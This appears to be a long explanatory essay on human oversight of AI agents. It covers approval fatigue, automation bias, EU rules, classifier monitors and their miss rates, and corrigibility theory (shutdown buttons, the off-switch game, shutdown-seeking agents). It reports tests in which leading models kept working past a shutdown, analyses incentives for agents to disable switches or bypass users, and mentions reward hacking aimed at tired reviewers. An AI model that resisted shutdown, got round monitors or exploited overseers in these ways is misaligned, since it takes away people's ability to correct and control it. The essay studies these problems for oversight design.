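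A task's place in the table depends partly on how the system is designed. Railway's 48-hour delay moves deletions from the bottom right to the top left, where having a person check the logs once a day is good enough.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, suggest a simpler rule based on risk alone. AI would decide routine matters such as data entry, people would supervise moderately risky work such as content moderation, and AI would only assist with dangerous work such as surgery. But this rule ignores speed. Emergency braking is dangerous work, so the rule would leave the final decision to a human, who would usually make it too late.

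Lawyers also have doubts about reviewing an AI system's actions afterwards. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that such review becomes ineffective for managing risk when AI acts by itself, because regulation assumes that a firm's staff can foresee and control what its systems do. This is too pessimistic about actions whose results can be reversed, and it overlooks faults that only appear across many cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe several layers of oversight in a hospital. A radiologist corrects one report, while other staff look for trends across many reports and may suspend or retrain the system. Those trends could show that the system treats one group of patients worse than another, which nobody could tell from a single report.

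### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for an overseer to be effective:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
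- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that their mind wanders, may lack this.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible only if the first three conditions are all met. If an organisation puts someone in charge of a system when these conditions aren't met, it cannot fairly blame that person when things go wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers do become scapegoats for failures by designers or employers. In a drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured how people felt and doesn't show which group would have prevented more crashes.

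Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into practical questions. Is the relevant information available in time? Can the overseer notice it among everything else on the screen and interpret it correctly? Does the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and is there an intervention that is affordable and quick enough? They also count oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is a useful addition to the four conditions because an organisation can test it, and an overseer who appears to meet the conditions may still let most errors through.

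### Approving commands all day

A developer who approves a coding agent's commands all day easily meets some of these conditions. The agent waits for an answer, refusing a command stops it, and the developer usually has the authority to refuse.

It is harder for the user to understand what they are approving, because the prompt shows a line of code whose effect may depend on facts that aren't on the screen. Crane did not know that the token in his company's file could delete volumes, so even an attentive person in his position might have thought the agent's command was harmless. Checks also have to be quick, because a developer who spends five minutes on each prompt may save no time by using the agent. The person checking the agent is also the user who wants the job finished, which Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict. And after a few hundred harmless prompts, it takes unusual self-control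 to read the next one carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. How often users avoided the prompts is more revealing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

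Anthropic also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier from the start.

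Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace most manual approvals with an automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer with a live database might check more carefully. But the commands were plainly dangerous, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if real developers caught three times as many of these commands, they would still miss more than half.

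A low catch rate also makes the work inefficient. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a person who catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones answers about 73,500 prompts for each one they stop. At five seconds a prompt, that is about 100 hours of work.

People pay more attention to some requests than others. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. Most of them probably wanted something different and saw no danger, but they must have read the plan to know that, so it seems sensible to ask people about plans and leave routine commands to other checks. However, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, and an agent can depart from its plan.

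### Trust and lost practice

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than its record warrants, gets worse when the system is reliable. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is nearly always right, the overseer can reasonably attend to something else. If nothing bad happens for a long time, the overseer may stop checking altogether, which psychologists call learned carelessness.

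Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced group classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The radiologists could see the scans throughout, so the wrong suggestions seem to have affected how they read evidence they already had.

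*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a longer-term problem. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies, but without the routine work they lose the practice that would prepare them for those emergencies. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh had argued a year earlier that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. With Passi, they criticize companies for relying on human oversight while selling products that make people worse at it.

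Some evidence from medicine suggests that experts' skills can decline after they start using AI. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so other differences between the periods may explain part of the fall. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year and found that early gains in their work hid an erosion of their expertise.

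But these doctors were using AI to do their work, and the studies don't isolate the effect of supervising it. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task even less like oversight. The results support only the narrower claim that people lose a skill when they stop practising it. Someone who reads an agent's code closely every day may well keep learning, while someone who clicks "approve" every few seconds probably won't. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it looks more like tiredness than lost skill, and a break might reverse it.

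Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which suggests that experience doesn't only make people passive. They seem to move from approving the agent's actions to supervising its work, though nobody has shown that they interrupt at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that poor oversight could also spoil training. Developers often use human approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to read, training may reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible loop and have not measured it. It would be a form of reward hacking that exploits reviewers' mistakes.

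Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people are often unable to do what such policies require, and that the policies then make flawed systems look acceptable. He wanted governments to have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. Sterz and colleagues consider the research more mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and work suggesting that people get better at this if their training includes deliberate mistakes. Mixed evidence still supports Green's main proposal, because if oversight works in some places and fails in others, organisations have more reason to test it before they depend on it.

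### Repairing the job

Mitchell and colleagues recommend six groups of remedies. The first, *strategic friction*, makes people think before they approve. For example, a reviewer might record a judgement before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's answer cannot influence it. This would probably have helped Dratsch's radiologists. The second, *decision design*, means asking people less often and about larger units of work. An agent might work freely within set bounds and then present a finished batch of changes for review.

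*Workload and scheduling* covers breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks. *Trainings and exercises* include regularly doing the work without AI, which is the most direct answer to Bainbridge. *Role design* means choosing overseers who know the subject, rewarding them for careful review, and making sure they don't benefit from approving the work. A developer who is using the AI always benefits from approving its work, so someone else has to review serious decisions.

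The remaining group, *behavioural monitoring*, measures how well overseers perform. A company can check whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. It can also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results or reviewers could learn to game the measure. Planted errors still seem to be the most valuable item on the list, because without them a company can't tell an overseer who finds nothing wrong from one who isn't looking.

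Most of these remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more work on how well they work with agents. There is early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A company that adopted every remedy would also lose some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

A common objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Users of Claude Code adapted quickly to constant prompts, many of them by switching the prompts off. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better-aligned systems will not need overseers. They say that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences will not produce them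 if the humans giving the feedback have stopped paying attention.

### A missile warning and an acne prescription

On 3 June 1980, a false alarm at the US Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft. Screens showed Soviet missiles approaching, and the number kept changing. The command's staff contacted NORAD, the American and Canadian organisation that ran the warning system. NORAD's screens showed no attack, and the satellites and radars had not detected any launch. Engineers later traced the fault to a computer chip in the equipment that sent messages to the command posts.

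The staff met the conditions for effective oversight unusually well. They had the authority to treat the warning as false, a few minutes to decide, and a strong motive to get it right. They also had reason to doubt the screens, since someone had caused a similar alarm seven months earlier by loading a training exercise into the live system. Most importantly, they had evidence that did not pass through the faulty equipment. A developer approving an agent's commands, by contrast, usually sees only what the agent presents. If the agent is wrong about which database it is about to delete, its explanation will repeat the mistake. A second source, such as a list of volumes straight from the hosting company, would be more useful than a longer explanation.

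This one success doesn't show that people are reliable in a crisis. Such serious alarms were also rare, while a developer may face hundreds of prompts a day.

Utah is trying a different approach, loosening oversight as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 through 500, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample for later patients. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

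This is a sensible place to start, because a patient can usually stop using a cream that causes trouble, but the number of prescriptions reviewed is small. If the physician finds no bad prescriptions among the first 100, that gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 per cent are bad. After 500, the figure is about 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that the physician catches every bad prescription. A physician who catches only half can rule out only rates twice as high, and one who approves as readily as Anthropic's testers learns very little from 100 clean results. Utah could test how many the physician catches, at little expense, by mixing some deliberately wrong prescriptions into those under review and making sure that none reach a patient. The pilot is too recent to count as a success, but its design is good, with authority that grows in steps and a form of oversight to match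 each step.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the requirements reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", as quoted in the *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*.

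The strictest rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who only countersigns the first one's decision adds little.

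Compared with the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, Article 14 is strong on understanding and the power to intervene but weak on attention and motive. It names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it. A warning would probably not have prevented the bias in Dratsch's radiologists. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, criticises the Act for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems and doing too little about design and context as causes of the bias. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but an organisation could formally meet all these requirements and still give its overseers 500 decisions a day.

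These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, explains that the amendment delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and by 12 months for AI in products already covered by other EU safety law. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products. An ordinary coding agent is not on the high-risk list, so even then the rules will probably not cover the developer who approves commands all day.

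### Using AI to oversee AI

If people cannot read everything an agent does, another AI system might help them. It could sort an agent's actions so that a person sees only the doubtful ones, or point out flaws in a long piece of work. In a more ambitious version, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Researchers call these approaches scalable oversight. They depend on the hope that judging a specific criticism is easier than finding the flaw unaided. For example, a reader who would not have spotted an error in a proof may see it when someone points to the line.

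Sterz and colleagues describe an example in which the system gives a set of answers that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people choosing from such a set were more accurate than people choosing from all the options.

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code is a simpler and much more widely used example. A separate classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. The test covered only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many safe ones the classifier would block.

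Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

The obvious objection is that the classifier needs checking too. The programmer Simon Willison, who agrees that asking people to approve everything is unsafe, pointed out that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic's figures suggest that adding a human reviewer would help very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the catch rate from 89 to 89.6 per cent. They refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier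 caught but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to spot as well.

Attackers make the problem worse because they can look for whatever the helper overlooks. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, attempts to hijack Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without the automatic check and never with it, so the evaluation provides only limited evidence of how well the check works.

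People can check the helper without needing an endless chain of checkers. A classifier has one narrow job, so its developers can test it on thousands of known cases, which they cannot do with a tired employee. People can then review a sample of its decisions and the cases where its confidence is low. This works best if the helper and the agent have different training and information, and if neither can influence the other. It works less well for long or highly skilled work, where people may not know the right verdict and so cannot test the helper against it.

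Even a good classifier leaves people with the most difficult part of the job. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have looked at a command for hours, which is the situation Bainbridge described in 1983. These requests are rare, though, and the agent can wait while the user finds out what it has been doing.

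## Keeping the ability to stop and correct a system

Someone who notices an agent doing damage can help only if the agent stops when told to. Stopping one is usually easy today. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that programmers can easily make a simple program shut down at the press of a button. This becomes harder when a system can consider alternatives to shutting down, such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. As Omohundro and Bostrom argued about self-protection, an agent that expects to achieve more by continuing to run has a reason to do one of these things.

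Some models have already kept working past a shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes what he considers the most comprehensive test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. The researchers gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

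Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence that systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. The models had orders to finish the problems, and nothing suggested that the shutdown would do more than interrupt that work. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that the way to comply was to keep requesting problems. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to come from unclear or conflicting instructions rather than a general aim of staying on. That is reassuring about the models, but an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

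### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They list four requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new agents. Most of their paper concerns a shutdown button, which they treat as a simplified case of correction in general.

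An obvious design gives the agent its ordinary goal until somebody presses the shutdown button, then rewards it for shutting down. The difficulty is choosing the size of that reward. Suppose that finishing a job earns the agent 10 points and that people will press the button with a probability of one half. The agent can give up 1 point to guarantee either that nobody presses the button or that somebody does. The table shows the agent's expected score for each choice.

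| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent pressing | Cause pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent does best to prevent the button from shutting it down. If the reward is too high, the agent does best to get itself shut down, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do something harmful so that people press the button. In this example the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 8 and 12. If interfering lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. The right reward also changes over time, because an agent that has just won the lottery can expect to achieve more by staying on than it could the day before.

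Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way round this. He imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the slightest hint of betrayal. A very intelligent system could try to take control of the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues developed a version in which the reward for shutting down adjusts so that the agent always expects the same reward whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. They proved that such an agent would not give up any reward, however small, to change the chance of being shut down.

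Unfortunately, the agent also has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose it runs a building site and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra effort. The agent would gain nothing from that effort, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever goes wrong in a shutdown, so it would leave the feature out.

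The second flaw is that the agent can raise its expected score by arranging its own shutdown after bad outcomes. For example, if it will score 10 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, it expects to score 5 by just watching. But it could build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score with the button unpressed would be 10, and the adjustment would make shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent's expected score would double even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. In a more serious setting, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it lost.

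Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, because an agent that still had a reason to deceive would look for methods that the definition of deception had missed. They knew of no goal that met all their requirements, and they thought a solution might require an agent that doesn't maximise a score.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, kept the maximising agent but made it uncertain about what to maximise. Russell, a co-author, later built his proposal for safer machines on this idea. In the game, a machine tries to do what is best for one human without fully knowing her preferences. It can take a planned action at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by telling the human its plan and letting her allow the action or switch the machine off.

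Suppose a machine's action is worth either +10 or −20 to the person overseeing it, and the machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of +10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If she always chooses correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10. The machine needs no special reward for accepting shutdown, because its aim is to do what is good for her and she stops it only when the action would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

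Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, which equals 6 − 14*e*. This is better than switching off if *e* is below 3/7, so the machine should still ask the human even if she is wrong about two times in five. The limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs with probability *e* | Deferring is best if *e* is below |
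|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 − 14*e* | 3/7 (43%) |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 9 − 11*e* | 2/11 (18%) |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | about 2% |

If the machine is 99 per cent sure its action is good, nearly every mistake the human could make would stop a good action, so asking her is worthwhile only if she is almost never wrong. If the machine is completely certain, it should not defer to a fallible human, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds. In this game, the machine should defer only if it is uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough.

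Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a machine to ignore an adult whose judgement it rated as low as a toddler's, even if the machine was confident and wrong, which is when people most need an off switch.

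A single error rate is also a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, while *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error. The pattern matters a great deal. Suppose a human stops only 13.6 per cent of bad actions, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, and wrongly stops 3 per cent of good ones. If the machine is 60 per cent confident that its action is good, deferring to her is worth about −1.1, so it would do better to switch itself off. At 90 per cent, deferring and acting at once are both worth almost exactly 7. Even a machine with good goals therefore has hardly any reason to defer to an overseer who approves nearly everything.

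Designers cannot fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also concede that, in their game, the machine can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. With another source of information, the machine might have a reason to disable the switch, learn her preferences from that source and then decide for itself.

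### What the proof assumes

Uncertainty makes a machine defer to a human only if the possibilities it considers include the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which they don't. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. In one machine in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine treat the −50 as +54. That machine doesn't know whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than 1, so it ignores the human's advice and even her order to shut down. Averaged over all the machines, the resulting losses are 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 that anyone can gain from a game.

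Carey then gives the machine a hard-wired rule to obey shutdown orders. The human can ask for the safe action and shut down any machine that starts the risky one, which brings the average to 0.9. But if a faulty machine can avoid situations where the button works, it will, and the losses return. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough for people to verify, and should work even if the rest of the software is badly wrong. This is persuasive, because people are most likely to press the button when something else has already failed. Carey's conclusion doesn't explain how to keep the machine from having a reason to remove the mechanism.

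The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a machine has code that will delete some files for a user. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

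| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the user cannot tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the machine instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. The machine therefore does best to bypass the user half the time, even though it has exactly the same goal as the user and she makes no errors of reasoning.

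The obvious remedy is for the machine to tell the user which code it has. The average score then rises to 2, and the machine can always defer to her. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. But a partial remedy can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asks if the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, the best average rises from 1 to 4/3, but the machine runs one of its two types of code without asking. An agent that has read 10,000 files can't pass on everything in them, so these cases may be common, though Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. In this game, bypassing the user is good for her by definition, but it becomes worrying if the scores leave out something she cares about.

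*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the decision theory behind the result. Deferring is a way of learning what the human wants, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. But his proof applies only to agents that maximise their average score and are certain to revise their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may turn information down because it could be misleading. Revising beliefs perfectly also takes too much computation for any realistic machine, and a sensible machine would allow for the chance of getting it wrong. In either case, the machine can sometimes rationally refuse to learn what the human wants, and then it has no reason to defer.

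Neth's remaining objection is that the machine may misunderstand the answer. In one of his examples, an assistant called Rob thinks a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. The gain from asking is so small that Rob should book without asking if he would misread her yes or no more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

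The objection about misunderstanding is the most serious of the three in practice, because people often give ambiguous instructions. The other two show that deference is not guaranteed, but a machine that occasionally has reason to refuse information might still defer nearly always. Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising an average score. If so, both the proof that machines would defer and the proofs that they would resist apply less to these models than they seem to.

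### Agents that do not mind the button

Other researchers have tried to build agents that accept interruption without having to learn anything from it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. The robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. In the long run, it might even learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

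Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They found that whether it does so depends on the learning method. With Q-learning, a standard method, the robot rates an action as if it will make the best available choice afterwards, so a forced shutdown does not lower the rating. With Sarsa, another method, the robot rates an action by what it actually does next, including shutting down in the rain, so it learns to avoid going out. A small change to Sarsa removes the problem. The proofs require that interruptions still leave the robot enough chances to explore.

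Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether this could work for methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers often use such methods to train language models. A language model can also learn about off switches by reading, without ever being interrupted. Another problem is that an agent that ignores the possibility of interruption won't prepare for one. A robot that loses power at two every morning should first put down what it is carrying, and they think preparing for scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

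In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley uses decision theory to look for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. According to Thorstad's account of the first theorem, an agent that meets all the conditions will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause it if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. The theorems help designers see what an agent would have to lack to leave the button alone.

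One of the conditions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them, and a designer might try to remove that condition. Thorstad also describes his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat it, but once he has asked, it prefers to drop it. An agent with preferences like these could want to finish its job and still stop on request. This describes well what people want from an agent, but it does not explain how to train one.

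Thornley's own proposal is an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. If it is going to run for an hour, it would rather sort 600 boxes than 500, but it has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. This differs from the indifference that Armstrong proposed, because an indifferent agent will choose whichever option comes with even the smallest bonus. Someone who cannot say whether they would rather be a lawyer or a musician usually still can't say when the law firm offers another £10 a year. An agent that lacked a preference in this way would have no reason to give up anything to run longer. Thorstad argues, however, that the technical solutions proposed so far greatly reduce how well a system performs, and that better evidence of resistance is needed to tell whether that loss is justified.

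Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the system's only final goal. People could then get the system to work by offering to switch it off when it finished. It would have little reason to gather power for later, and if it became able to break through its restrictions, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would alert the developers. The danger, listed in the last row of the first table, is that the system would misbehave to get people to switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that they can overcome this. Doing so would at least require honest work to be a more dependable route to shutdown than threats.

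Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can satisfy all the requirements of Soares and colleagues in every setting where an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. An agent that is off receives no further reward, while one that tampers receives more than it could ever get honestly. Nayebi therefore gives the agent several separate goals in a strict order, with deference and other safety goals above the task. The order works like the one in a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same, so doing the task better cannot make up for disobeying.

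Ranking goals in a strict order prevents the agent from trading safety for success, but it makes mistakes in the higher goals much more damaging. An agent that puts a working off switch above everything else might spend all its time making the switch slightly more reliable and never start the job. Soares and colleagues foresaw this and warned against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs". Designers could instead require the switch to be only reliable enough, but then they have to define "enough" correctly. A mistake like Carey's wrong sign would be just as damaging in that requirement, since no lower goal could outweigh it.

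### Deferring to a bad master

All these designs assume that the person who can switch the system off should be in control. That person may be a criminal or a tyrant, and the off-switch game doesn't protect against this, because a good action in the game is one that the human wants. If she wants to commit a robbery, the machine proposes ways to help and waits for her approval.

A system can accept shutdown without obeying every order. It can refuse to help with a robbery and still let the robber switch it off, after which it is no use to her. Shutdown helps someone with bad intentions only if the system was protecting someone, for example by keeping a patient alive or raising an alarm. Orseau and Armstrong also want agents that people can interrupt only in the ways the designers have specified, so the system need not accept a stranger's order to stop.

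Correction in the full sense includes changing what the system aims at, which this answer doesn't cover. If a system refuses to help with a crime, its owner can retrain it until it agrees, and a fully corrigible system would allow the retraining and perhaps help with it. A system that resisted retraining would be safer in the hands of a bad owner, but if its values were faulty, it would also stop a good owner from repairing them.

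As long as nobody can verify a system's moral judgement, it seems better for the system to refuse to do harm but not to resist correction. A system meant to resist only bad masters would have to judge who is bad, and one with faulty values could judge wrongly with just as much confidence. Carey's machine with the wrong sign would conclude that the person trying to shut it down was mistaken. The case for not resisting correction would weaken if people found reliable ways to test a system's moral judgement. This approach also offers little protection to people living under a government that controls both the off switch and the training. Their protection has to come from limits on who may give a system orders or change its aims.

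## Containment, restricted access and AI that only answers questions

Containment means using technical barriers to limit what an AI system can reach or affect. Its appeal is that it does not depend on the system stopping when told to. For example, an agent that can reach only a copy of a company's files cannot delete the originals. Although these barriers also block useful work, some researchers have gone further and proposed systems that only answer questions.

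### An office agent under five restrictions

A hypothetical wholesaler with 20 staff uses an agent to pay its suppliers. About 60 invoices arrive by email each day. The agent checks them against the company's orders, pays them, files them and answers suppliers' questions. To save time, the office manager has given it her login, so it can read everyone's email, change any file and spend all £400,000 in the company's account. The table shows five ways to restrict the agent, each considered separately.

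| Measure | How the wholesaler applies it | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent runs on an isolated machine that can reach only the email and payment systems | Damage to the company's other computers | The agent can't look up a supplier's new address online |
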